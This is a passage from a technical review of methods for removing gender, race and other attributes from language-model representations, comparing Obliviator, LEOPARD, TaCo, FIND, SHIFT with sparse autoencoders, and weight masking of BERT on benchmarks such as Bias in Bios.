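Akbari and colleagues do not report the occupation accuracy that goes with these gaps. The closest figures are in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), which tests Obliviator on the same kind of BERT representations. Occupation accuracy was about 80% before removal. When gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, occupation accuracy was about 56% for the unsupervised version and 61% for the supervised one.

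These accuracies were probably measured after a more thorough removal of gender information than the fairness figures were. An average difference of 1.47 points over 28 occupations adds up to 41 points. Among equally many men and women, someone who knew only the predicted occupations could guess gender correctly about 60% of the time (50% plus a quarter of 41 points). Gender must have been at least as easy to guess from the representation behind those predictions. Reaching the gap of 4.6 points may therefore have reduced accuracy by less than the drop to 56% or 61% suggests.

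The loss of occupation accuracy also varies with the language model and its training. With fine-tuned BERT, occupation accuracy was still around 85% when gender accuracy had fallen to about 60%. For supervised removal on DeepSeek, Akbari and colleagues describe the loss as mild and conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and occupation. Simai and colleagues found a larger loss on DeepSeek. In their runs, occupation accuracy fell from 84.8% to between 50% and 70% when Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to about 57%.

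### Moving each text to a classifier's boundary

Iskander and colleagues had earlier extended INLP to nonlinear classifiers. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection, trains a small neural network f to predict gender. A positive output means one gender, a negative output the other, and zero means that the network considers both equally likely. The method then moves every representation towards the nearest point where the output is zero:

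x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the output rises fastest. The method uses this gradient instead of the training loss's, which almost vanishes for texts whose gender the network predicts confidently, even though those texts need to move most. After one step, the method trains a new network and repeats. The formula is the INLP projection if f is linear, but one step may not reach the boundary if f is curved.

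On frozen BERT representations of biographies, gradient-based projection lowered leakage to a nonlinear probe from 99.3% to 69.7%, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. The gender gap in errors narrowed from 15.6 to 9.9 points. In the same test, INLP lost more occupation accuracy and left leakage at 95.8%. Gradient-based projection therefore reduces unequal errors with little loss of accuracy, but it leaves much of the gender information in place.

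### Deleting components: TaCo

TaCo splits the representations into 20 components and deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. Jourdan and colleagues compute the components with standard decompositions such as principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the data vary most. To judge how much each component matters, they randomly weaken it and measure how much the outputs of a gender classifier and an occupation classifier change. After the deletion, they retrain the occupation classifier on the remaining components.

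Some components have a recognizable meaning. In RoBERTa, one component had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and it responded mainly to words such as "she" and "his". Another had an importance of 16% for gender and 12% for occupation, and it reflected occupations with an uneven gender balance, such as dietitian and software engineer. The first is an easy choice to delete, but deleting the second also harms the main task.

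TaCo hid gender from two-layer neural network probes better than INLP, RLACE and LEACE did, with a similar loss of occupation accuracy. Jourdan and colleagues argue that TaCo destroys the information, so no model can recover it. That is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones may also contain gender information. For example, a component they associate with professors had an importance of 33% for occupation and 12% for gender.

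### Matching distributions with a projection: LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also use the quantity D from Obliviator's measure but call it maximum mean discrepancy. Their method, LEOPARD, uses only projections. It looks for the projection onto a chosen number of dimensions that minimizes D. In the four-point example, it could keep the first number and drop the second.

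The number of dimensions kept controls the trade-off between hiding gender and predicting occupation. A version that first applies LEACE worked better, because strong linear traces of gender are hard to remove by minimising D alone. On BERT representations of biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions left gender accuracy at 55.9% and occupation accuracy at 65.5%. Keeping 50 lowered both to 54.1%.

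A milder setting, with 250 dimensions, is more useful for fairness. Occupation accuracy was 70.1%, and the gap fell from 15.6 points to 10.6. The differences between the shares of women and men assigned to each occupation added up to 40 points, almost the same as Obliviator's 41, but Obliviator's gap was less than half as large.

LEOPARD did less well at removing race from tweets. With 15 dimensions left, race accuracy was 57.2% and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. Two earlier methods that transform the representation with a neural network, FaRM and KRaM, both had a race accuracy of 53.7% and a sentiment accuracy of 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a linear projection may have to discard many dimensions to remove information the encoder stores nonlinearly.

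### Rebuilding the text without gender: the October 2026 method

Simai and colleagues keep Obliviator's measure for removing gender but preserve the rest of the information differently. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder e compresses the representation x into a code z and a decoder d tries to rebuild x. The decoder also receives the gender label c:

Loss = ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

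The decoder receives the gender as c, so z does not need to contain it. Everything else in x has to pass through z, or the reconstruction will be poor. The method therefore needs no occupation or sentiment labels. Changing c before decoding produces a version of the representation with the other gender.

Obliviator argues that HSIC is suitable for removing information but unreliable for preserving it. Multiplying z by a constant can change its HSIC with x, although z still contains the same information. Two codes can therefore have the same HSIC with x but preserve very different amounts of information about it.

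The table compares results for frozen BERT on Bias in Bios. Always guessing "man" is right for about 54% of people. The last three rows are approximate values from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based projection | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, supervised | 56% | 61% |
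| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

The probes differed between studies. Those in the last three rows had five hidden layers, so LEOPARD's lead over Obliviator may be partly due to a weaker test. The autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is more reliable because both were tested with the same probes. It also held for GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek. However, this comparison comes from the newer method's developers.

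The autoencoder's lead was smaller on the dialect tweets. When the predictions for the two groups differed by about three percentage points, it reached roughly 69% sentiment accuracy with BERT, compared with about 60% for unsupervised Obliviator and 67% for the supervised version. The two-point lead over the supervised version is slight, since the values were read from curves, but the autoencoder did not use sentiment labels.

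### How much information perfect erasure can leave

Simai and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can keep. If z is a fixed function of x and is independent of the attribute c, then

I(x; z) ≤ H(x | c)

The left side is the information z contains about x. The right side is the information left in x once c is known. In the four-point example, specifying one of the four points takes two bits. Gender accounts for one of them, so an erased representation can keep at most one bit. Keeping only the first number reaches this limit.

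They prove that z always reaches the limit if z is independent of c and the decoder can rebuild x perfectly from z and c. The result assumes that x combines the attribute with content independent of it. Occupation breaks this assumption whenever men and women have different jobs.

A representation that reaches the limit may still be useless for the main task. Suppose there are equally many men and women, x records only gender and whether someone is a surgeon, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. Let z be 1 for male surgeons and for women who are not surgeons, and 0 for everyone else. Then z is 1 for 80% of each group, so it reveals nothing about gender. Together, z and gender reveal exactly who is a surgeon. But without gender, z does not help to predict occupation, because half of the people with each value of z are surgeons. If 70% of the men were surgeons instead, the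 only fixed function of x that could hide gender completely would be one that gives everyone the same value.

Real representations take many more values, which leaves more room for compromise. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened the link between the attribute and one of three hidden features. Probes predicted the attribute no better than chance throughout. The linked feature became steadily harder to recover from z, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

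The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a perfectly erased representation, because HSIC on a finite sample is only an estimate and the networks may converge to a poor solution. Akbari and colleagues describe guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

### Different probes, different answers

A probe's failure to predict gender is evidence only about probes of the same kind, trained in the same way. Akbari and colleagues trained a single four-layer network to remove gender. Neural-network probes with two hidden layers then did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural-network probes, these reached a similar accuracy. The gender information had therefore not been removed, and the first neural-network probes had failed to learn how to use it.

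They therefore also checked whether a probe could fit the texts it was trained on. A flexible probe can often memorise its training examples even when it fails on new ones. If it cannot fit even the training examples, men's and women's representations probably overlap closely. When Obliviator was applied to biographies, the training accuracy of a probe with five hidden layers fell almost to the guessing rate.

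Simai and colleagues tested their autoencoder with several kinds of probe. For race in the mention task, where guessing gives 50%, a neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar texts, 57.3%. Testing with only the neural network would have underestimated the leakage.

They also tested for dependence without training a probe. They computed HSIC between the codes and the race labels of new tweets, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance alone would produce. In the mention task, the dependence was significant in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. In the sentiment task, it was significant in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000, although all the additional probes had scored within one point of the guessing rate.

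## Switching off features that people judge irrelevant: FIND (2020)

Almost all the methods above need texts labelled by gender, and someone must decide in advance to remove gender. A person can instead look at what a trained classifier has learned and switch off the parts irrelevant to the task. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) turns this idea into a procedure and tests it on classifiers of biographies and of abusive messages.

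### From word clouds to a mask

Their classifier is a small convolutional network with 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter scores every phrase of its length in the text, and the network keeps only the highest score. The representation f therefore consists of 30 numbers, called features. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, the program collects the highest-scoring phrase from each training text and draws these phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for higher scores.
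2. Ten crowd workers look at each cloud and choose the class it fits, for example "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either".
3. The program compares the majority's choice with the class that the feature supports in the final layer. If the two differ, it switches the feature off.
4. It retrains the final layer on the original data but leaves the filters as they were.

Step 3 uses a weight mask Q:

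p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here p contains the predicted probabilities, W the final layer's weights and b a constant for each class. W has one row per class and one column per feature. Q has the same shape and starts as all ones, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. Setting column i of Q to zero stops the prediction for every class from depending on feature i, but the network still computes the feature, so it stays in the representation. Later methods train an algorithm to choose masks like Q.

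The procedure works only if people can judge a feature from its word cloud. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on 500 restaurant reviews and ranking the features by the workers' ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the classes, from 0.732 to 0.676. Disabling the ten worst-rated ones raised it slightly, to 0.743. The ratings were less reliable for recurrent networks, where disabling the middle ten features lowered performance more than disabling the best ten, probably because the word clouds did not describe those features accurately.

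### Surgeons and nurses

For the first gender test, they trained networks on 3,832 biographies of surgeons and nurses, collected with De-Arteaga's code. The instructions told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either occupation. The first measure of bias concerns surgeons mislabelled as nurses, which count as false positives:

False-positive disparity = |FPR − FPR_men| + |FPR − FPR_women|

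FPR is the share of all surgeons whom the classifier mislabels. FPR_men is the same share among biographies that contain words such as "he" or "husband", and FPR_women is the share among those with words such as "she" or "wife". The false-negative disparity is the same measure for nurses mislabelled as surgeons. If each biography contained words of only one gender, the false-positive disparity would equal the size of the true-positive-rate gap for surgeons. In practice the groups overlap, since a woman's biography that mentions her husband belongs to both.

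The table includes a second test, on abusive tweets. All figures are averages over three networks.

| Test data | Who chose | Features disabled | Macro F1 | False-positive disparity | False-negative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | – | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies | Crowd | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies | One annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
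| Tweets | – | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Tweets | Crowd | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Tweets | One annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On biographies, disabling the features the crowd chose removed about a third of the false-positive disparity and more than half of the false-negative disparity. The crowd kept some features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", because these phrases do indicate an occupation. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced both disparities further, and macro F1 was only 0.001 lower than with the crowd's choices. Biographies of surgeons and nurses use distinctive vocabularies, so the remaining features could probably still distinguish most of them.

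### When one feature mixes gender and the task

The second test used tweets, with racist and sexist ones labelled as abusive. Classifiers trained on this dataset tend to flag harmless texts about women. Here the crowd's choices increased both disparities. The strict annotator had to disable 18 of the 30 features to bring the disparities below their original levels, and macro F1 fell by four points.

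Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested these networks on Wikipedia comments. The crowd's choices again increased the bias. The strict rule reduced the false-negative disparity, left the false-positive disparity close to its original 0.052, and lowered macro F1 by about one point. These results add little evidence because the original networks detected abusive comments poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.179 for that class.

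Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers had good reason to call them relevant to abuse. To see why such features are hard to deal with, suppose that a filter adds 0.4 for "girls" and 0.6 for "terrible":

- "these girls are terrible" scores 1.0
- "these boys are terrible" scores 0.6
- "these girls are great" scores 0.4

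Leaving the feature on makes a compliment to girls look two thirds as abusive as an insult to boys, but switching it off removes the classifier's evidence for both insults. Retraining the final layer changes how much the whole score counts, but not the proportions within it. Removing the 0.4 while keeping the 0.6 would require changing the filter itself, which FIND leaves frozen.

The same example suggests how the crowd could have made matters worse. Suppose another feature responds only to "girls", and the final layer gives it a negative weight that cancels the unwanted 0.4. Workers would judge the word irrelevant to abuse, and disabling its feature would remove the correction. This is only one possible mechanism, since Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not explain the increase. A projection such as INLP could remove a weighted combination of the two features, whereas this mask can only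 remove whole features.

They suggest using FIND with representations that keep different patterns in separate features. They also note that using it with BERT would be laborious, because people would have to inspect all 768 features.

### SHIFT and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find features that each stand for one thing. They split an activation x, the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token, into a sum:

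x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction, and f_i(x) measures how active feature i is. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Simai and colleagues' autoencoder compressed the representation, but a sparse autoencoder has many more features than x has numbers. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

where x̂ is the sum without ε(x). The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one token. Training needs ordinary text but no labels.

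Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. They used the features in a method called SHIFT, which they tested on biographies of professors and nurses.

The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the gender and profession labels were identical, and a projection trained to remove one would also have removed the other. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from the model's second-to-last layer, averaged over each biography. They estimated how much setting each autoencoder feature to zero would change the classifier's predictions, and found 67 features with a large effect.

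For each of the 67 features, the researchers then examined the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". The features they kept included one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". After switching off the 55, they could also retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies.

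The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
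| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. When Marks and colleagues used labels instead of human judgement to choose features, picking the 55 that most affected gender accuracy on balanced data, overall accuracy was the same but accuracy for the worst group was 13 points lower.

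The gender column shows how well the profession classifier's own answers match gender labels, so it does not measure leakage. On balanced data, a perfect profession classifier would score exactly 50%. The 52.0% shows that the classifier had stopped using gender, but a new probe might still find gender in the activations.

FIND changes weights, whereas SHIFT changes activations. Setting feature i to zero turns x into

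x − f_i(x) v_i

and the later layers continue from this altered activation. The edit has to be repeated for every token of every new text, so the autoencoders must run alongside the model. In FIND's final layer, zeroing a column of W and zeroing the feature itself would give the same prediction, because that column multiplies only that feature. Unlike a projection, SHIFT subtracts something only when the feature is active. It cannot touch gender information in ε(x), which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

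### Deleting words works about as well

The biographies may have been too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that switching off ten of the 55 features was almost enough. These ten come from the autoencoder directly after the embedding layer, where an activation still represents a single token without its context. Switching off only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were switched off.

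The post also tests a method that needs no autoencoder. With pronouns and titles such as "Mr" deleted, a linear classifier trained on the male professors and female nurses reached 93.7% accuracy on balanced data and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. This classifier used activations from an earlier layer than SHIFT's did, and with the same layer it reached only 86.5%.

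This does not contradict the earlier finding that gender remains predictable after such deletions. Professors and nurses write about very different work, so a classifier can separate them without using the weaker gender clues that remain. The post attributes the problem to the dataset rather than to SHIFT. One commenter accepts that deletion matches SHIFT here and wonders whether SHIFT would also fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter adds that SHIFT can reveal misleading cues nobody had noticed, while deletion only works on cues that are already known.

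### SHIFT as a benchmark

Most later work has used SHIFT to compare autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and scored the result as

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

The three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after the removal, the same classifier before it, and a classifier trained directly on the intended label. For the original SHIFT experiment without retraining, S would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. They also tried a faster version with no judge, which selects features by their effect on a probe trained to predict gender. That version needs gender labels, so it loses the main advantage of human judgement.

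*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to more than 200 autoencoders. With most designs, larger autoencoders did worse when the same number of features was switched off. The researchers suspect that a broad feature splits into several narrower ones as the autoencoder grows, so switching off a few leaves the others active. One design, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size.

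Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the test on Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model. For a widely used autoencoder with about 65,000 features, the average score was 0.174 with ten features disabled and 0.351 with 500. Disabling 500 features therefore recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue. These scores are not directly comparable with 0.86, because they come from a different model, a single autoencoder and two datasets.

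Chanin advises against using the test to rank autoencoders. When the test disabled 500 features, autoencoders scored lower the longer they were trained, though more training should have improved them. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders scored worse when the test disabled many features. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses the test as evidence that a new training method separates concepts better. Chanin's results weaken that evidence, but they are about comparing autoencoders and do not show that a person who inspects each feature would choose badly which ones to disable.

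### Mixed features in larger models

Weakening a feature instead of switching it off does not fully solve the problem of mixed features, because it also works best where concepts overlap least. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) tested four methods of partial suppression. For all four, the precision of the removal correlated strongly (above 0.7) with how well the activations separated the concepts before suppression.

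Holstege and colleagues used projection to try to separate the influence of stereotypes from that of factual gender, but the two can overlap in language models. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared predictions based on stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse, with predictions based on factual gender, such as "she" for a woman. For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest part of Llama-3.1-8B that could reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The part they found for inferring gender from stereotypes was also fully sufficient for inferring it from pronouns.

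Veloso and Schütze then switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama and a second model, Olmo-7B. Both models became much worse at predicting the correct gender for words such as "woman". Some bias benchmarks missed this damage, because a model that has lost its knowledge of gender can look less biased. These experiments used neurons, so they do not rule out that autoencoder features separate stereotypes from knowledge of gender better.

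## Learning which weights to switch off: masked BERT (2021)

FIND needs people to judge every feature, and its mask covers only the final layer. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) instead freeze BERT's weights and use a training algorithm to learn two masks for them. One mask is for the property the classifier needs, and the other is for the property it should ignore. With the first mask applied, BERT's representation of a film review should reveal whether the review is positive but not the film's genre.

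The study has no gender experiment, so its results are evidence about gender only by analogy. Its two classification experiments test whether the method can separate sentiment from genre in film reviews, and toxicity from the author's race in tweets. The caption of one table mentions "gender information leakage", but the attribute measured there is film genre.

### Training a mask on frozen weights

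The masking technique comes from Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, who used it to adapt BERT to new tasks. Each weight W_ij gets a score M_ij, which starts at a random value. A fixed threshold τ turns the scores into a mask:

M*_ij = 1 if M_ij ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The model then computes with W ∘ M*, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Training changes the scores but never the weights.

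Ordinary gradient descent cannot train these scores. A tiny change in a score almost never carries it across the threshold, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this by ignoring the threshold on the way back. It computes how the loss would respond to a change in the mask value and applies the result to the score:

M_ij ← M_ij − η ∂L/∂M*_ij

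Here η is the step size. Suppose a weight is −0.3, its score is 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5. The gradient for the masked weight is −2, so the loss would fall if the masked weight rose. The gradient for the mask value is −0.3 × −2 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the score falls to 0.46 and the weight switches off, which raises its effective value from −0.3 to 0. A weight that is off still receives a gradient, so it can switch on again later.

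A finished mask needs one bit per weight and a fine-tuned copy of the model needs 32, so a mask takes up about 3% of the storage. Zhao and colleagues found that masked models did about as well as fine-tuned ones. Training worked reasonably well when 3% to 10% of the weights were switched off at the start. Starting with 95% off discarded too much of what BERT had learned, and starting with 1% off also hurt performance.

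### Triplets and overlapping masks

Zhang and colleagues train the two masks on triplets of texts. The first text shares its sentiment with the second and its genre with the third. For example, a triplet may consist of a positive review of a drama, a positive review of a horror film and a negative review of a drama. The loss for the sentiment mask is

L = max(‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + α, 0)

where z₀, z₁ and z₂ are the three representations under that mask, and α is 2. The loss reaches zero once the first review is at least 2 units closer to the other positive review than to the other drama review. The loss for the genre mask swaps the roles of the second and third texts. Where class labels are available, as they were for reviews and tweets, each mask also gets an ordinary classification loss.

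A further term discourages the masks from using the same weights:

L_overlap = (1/|L|) Σ 1[M_ij^(a) + M_ij^(b) > 1]

The sum runs over all masked weights and counts those that both masks keep, so weights that both masks switch off add nothing to it. Here |L| is the number of masked layers.

None of these terms measures leakage. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, 5 or −5 for sentiment and 0.5 or −0.5 for genre. Two positive reviews of different genres are 1 unit apart, and two drama reviews with opposite sentiments are 10 units apart. The triplet loss is max(1 − 10 + 2, 0) = 0, yet the second number reveals the genre of every film. The overlap term does not prevent this either, because two separate sets of weights can compute the same information. A larger α requires a wider separation, but raising it from 0.5 to 5 only lowered genre leakage from 74.8% to 70.3%.

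### Masking weights or activations

Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of mask. If h is the list of activations entering a layer and h′ the list leaving it, the two versions are

Masked weights: h′ = h(W ∘ M)

Masked activations: h′ = (h ∘ M)W

Within one layer, masking an activation has the same effect as switching off a whole row of weights, but a weight mask can also switch off individual weights. Suppose h is (2, 3) and the rows of W are (1, 4) and (5, 6), so the unmasked output hW is (17, 26). Masking the second activation gives (2, 8). Switching off just the 5 gives (2, 26), which leaves the second output unchanged.

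Masking weights therefore allows much finer choices than masking activations. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights to mask but only 768 activations. This may be why masking weights led to less leakage in all three comparisons below. Both versions masked only the last six of BERT's twelve layers. Masking the last three, the last nine or all twelve instead changed leakage by at most 1.5 points.

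### Masks compared with an adversary

The film reviews came from IMDB and covered only dramas and horror films. Zhang and colleagues sampled a training set in which 85% of the drama reviews were positive and 85% of the horror reviews were negative. The tweets came from authors who had reported their race as Black or white. In the training set, 85% of the tweets by Black authors had the label "toxic", compared with 15% of those by white authors. In the full collection, the shares were about 43% and 26%. In both test sets, all four combinations of label and genre or race were equally common.

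The 2021 study compared the masks with BERT as released, ordinary fine-tuning, and a BERT trained against an adversary by gradient reversal. It measured leakage with a single-layer probe trained on balanced data, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Another test swapped the roles of sentiment and genre.

| Method | Toxicity | Race leakage | Sentiment | Genre leakage | Genre | Sentiment leakage |
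|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT as released | 68.2% | 76.8% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 70.4% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Adversary | 70.2% | 67.0% | 86.8% | 80.3% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Masked weights | 70.4% | 59.8% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 87.0% | 73.0% |
| Masked activations | 71.4% | 63.5% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% |

Masked weights leaked less than the adversarially trained model in all three tests, by 7.2 points for race, 8.3 for genre and 2.5 for sentiment. They were also slightly more accurate on the main task. Masked activations did not outperform the adversarially trained model as consistently. When sentiment was the protected attribute, they leaked 3.5 points more at the same accuracy.

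Fine-tuning on the skewed tweets raised race leakage from 76.8% to 93.0%, presumably because race helped predict the toxicity labels. The other methods tended to label too many tweets by Black authors as toxic. With masks, the true-positive and true-negative rates differed less between Black and white authors.

Low leakage is of little use if the model fails at its main task. An older method based on a variational autoencoder had the lowest genre leakage, at 59.0%, but it classified sentiment correctly only 62.1% of the time.

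### The effect of the skewed training data

Part of the masks' lead may come from the triplets. A triplet that starts with a positive drama review also contains a positive horror review and a negative drama review, both of which are rare in the training set. Every triplet contains at least one review from a rare combination of sentiment and genre, although such reviews make up only 15% of the data. The triplets therefore weaken the link between sentiment and genre that the classifier would otherwise learn. Zhang and colleagues say the adversarial baseline uses the main-task loss and an adversary, but they don't mention triplets.

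Another of their experiments, on separating the meaning of sentences from syntax, suggests that the masks themselves also help. The masked models' syntax representations did better on tests of syntax than those of a BERT fine-tuned on the same triplets.

The advantage of masks also depends on how skewed the training data is. The next table gives sentiment accuracy after training on sets in which 15%, 25% or 50% of the drama reviews went against the usual pattern. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sentiment and genre.

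| Reviews against the pattern | Fine-tuned, average / worst | Adversary, average / worst | Masked weights, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 84.3% / 69.3% | 84.5% / 72.0% | 87.8% / 77.0% |
| 25% | 86.8% / 72.0% | 86.5% / 76.8% | 86.3% / 80.5% |
| 50% | 88.5% / 86.0% | 88.0% / 87.0% | 86.8% / 85.3% |

On the worst combination, masks were five points better than the adversary when the skew was strong but 1.7 points worse when there was no skew. Zhang and colleagues do not report leakage for the weaker skews, so it is unknown whether masks still leak less than an adversary when the training data are closer to balanced.

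The table also gives reason to doubt small differences in accuracy. The adversarially trained model averages 84.5% at the 15% setting, but 86.8% in the main comparison for what appears to be the same skew. That 2.3-point difference is larger than the masks' 1.2-point lead on sentiment there. The masks' lead on leakage is more convincing because it is several times larger for race and genre.

The leakage figures come from one simple kind of probe, and in the Obliviator experiments one kind of probe succeeded where another had failed. The 59.8% for race is therefore a lower bound on leakage, and a stronger probe could also change how the masks rank against the adversary. The comparison includes only a basic adversary, not an ensemble or Adversarial Scrubber.

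### Masks against gender bias and word shortcuts

Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, trained masks to reduce gender bias. They adapted movement pruning, a compression technique that learns a score for each weight or block of weights and drops those with low scores. They froze BERT's weights and trained scores for its attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between words. The loss had two terms. The first was the squared dot product between the embeddings of gendered words such as "woman" and stereotyped ones such as "nurse", which is zero when the two embeddings are orthogonal. The second was a penalty for moving away from the original model.

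Joniak and Aizawa measured bias by how often BERT preferred a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one, where 50% means no preference. In one version, masking blocks of 64 × 64 weights lowered this from 62.8% to 49.3%. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell from 79.3 to 66.0, and the score on its grammar task fell from 58.6 to 5.9. Switching off only entire attention heads did less damage but left more bias. The version with the highest GLUE score, 74.3, still preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.2% of the time. A model that had lost much of its language ability could also score close to 50% on the bias test, so part of the improvement may come from damage to the model. They did not train a gender probe.

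The masks were more useful for finding where to intervene. They mostly switched off heads in the middle layers, so Joniak and Aizawa applied the same loss to four early-middle layers through fine-tuning without pruning. One version lowered the preference to 53.5% and kept the GLUE score at 74.7.

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, studied classification but not gender. They started from a BERT already fine-tuned on its task and searched for the weights responsible for word shortcuts. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. This is often the case when the two share many words, so a classifier may learn to predict it whenever the words overlap.

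To find such shortcuts, they trained a weak model, either on very few examples or with only two layers, and assumed that it would learn little besides the shortcuts. They then trained the mask with a loss that gave less importance to examples the weak model classified correctly. On a test set where shared words are misleading, the best mask raised accuracy from 62.0% to 68.7%, slightly above the 67.8% from retraining all the weights. A mask trained with an ordinary loss reached only 64.2%. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.4% to 81.9%.

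This approach needs no labels for the unwanted property, but the weak model must rely on the shortcut being removed. Masks trained with the two weak models made the classifier worse on sentences with misleading negation words. Accuracy on those sentences rose from 78.5% to 79.0% when the weak model was given only the second sentence of each pair. Removing a gender shortcut would presumably require a weak model that relies on gender. Because each mask is separate from the weights, a user can switch between masks or return to the original classifier.

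Training a mask may not always be necessary. *BiasWipe* (Mamta, 2024) reports a way to identify and prune the weights responsible for unintended bias in toxicity classifiers without retraining or losing accuracy.

### Masks in models that generate text

The remaining studies concern text generation or question answering, and they measure the model's output instead of what a probe can recover.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used a learned mask only to locate bias in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave the model openings such as "The nurse said that" and replaced some heads' outputs with their outputs for "The man said that". They trained the mask to find the replacements that most changed the choice between "he" and "she" while least disturbing other predictions. They then fine-tuned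 the ten highest-scoring heads. Fine-tuning selected heads reduced gender bias and damaged the model's general language ability less than fine-tuning the whole model.

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) used a simple score, with no training, to choose which neurons to switch off. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "man" and "woman", and averaged the absolute difference in each neuron's activation. Setting the weights of up to 40 high-scoring neurons to zero reduced measured bias in some cases and increased it in others. The absolute value discards the direction of the difference, so the selection mixes neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that counteract it. They tested switching off neurons selected for gender on only one of their three models.

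A one-billion-parameter Llama model kept 99.5% of its general performance on average, which Martra and colleagues take as evidence that bias and general ability depend on separable parts of the model. But general benchmarks may miss the damage to knowledge of gender that Veloso and Schütze found. With 50 neurons switched off, the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the factually correct answer fell from 91.5% to 79.9%.

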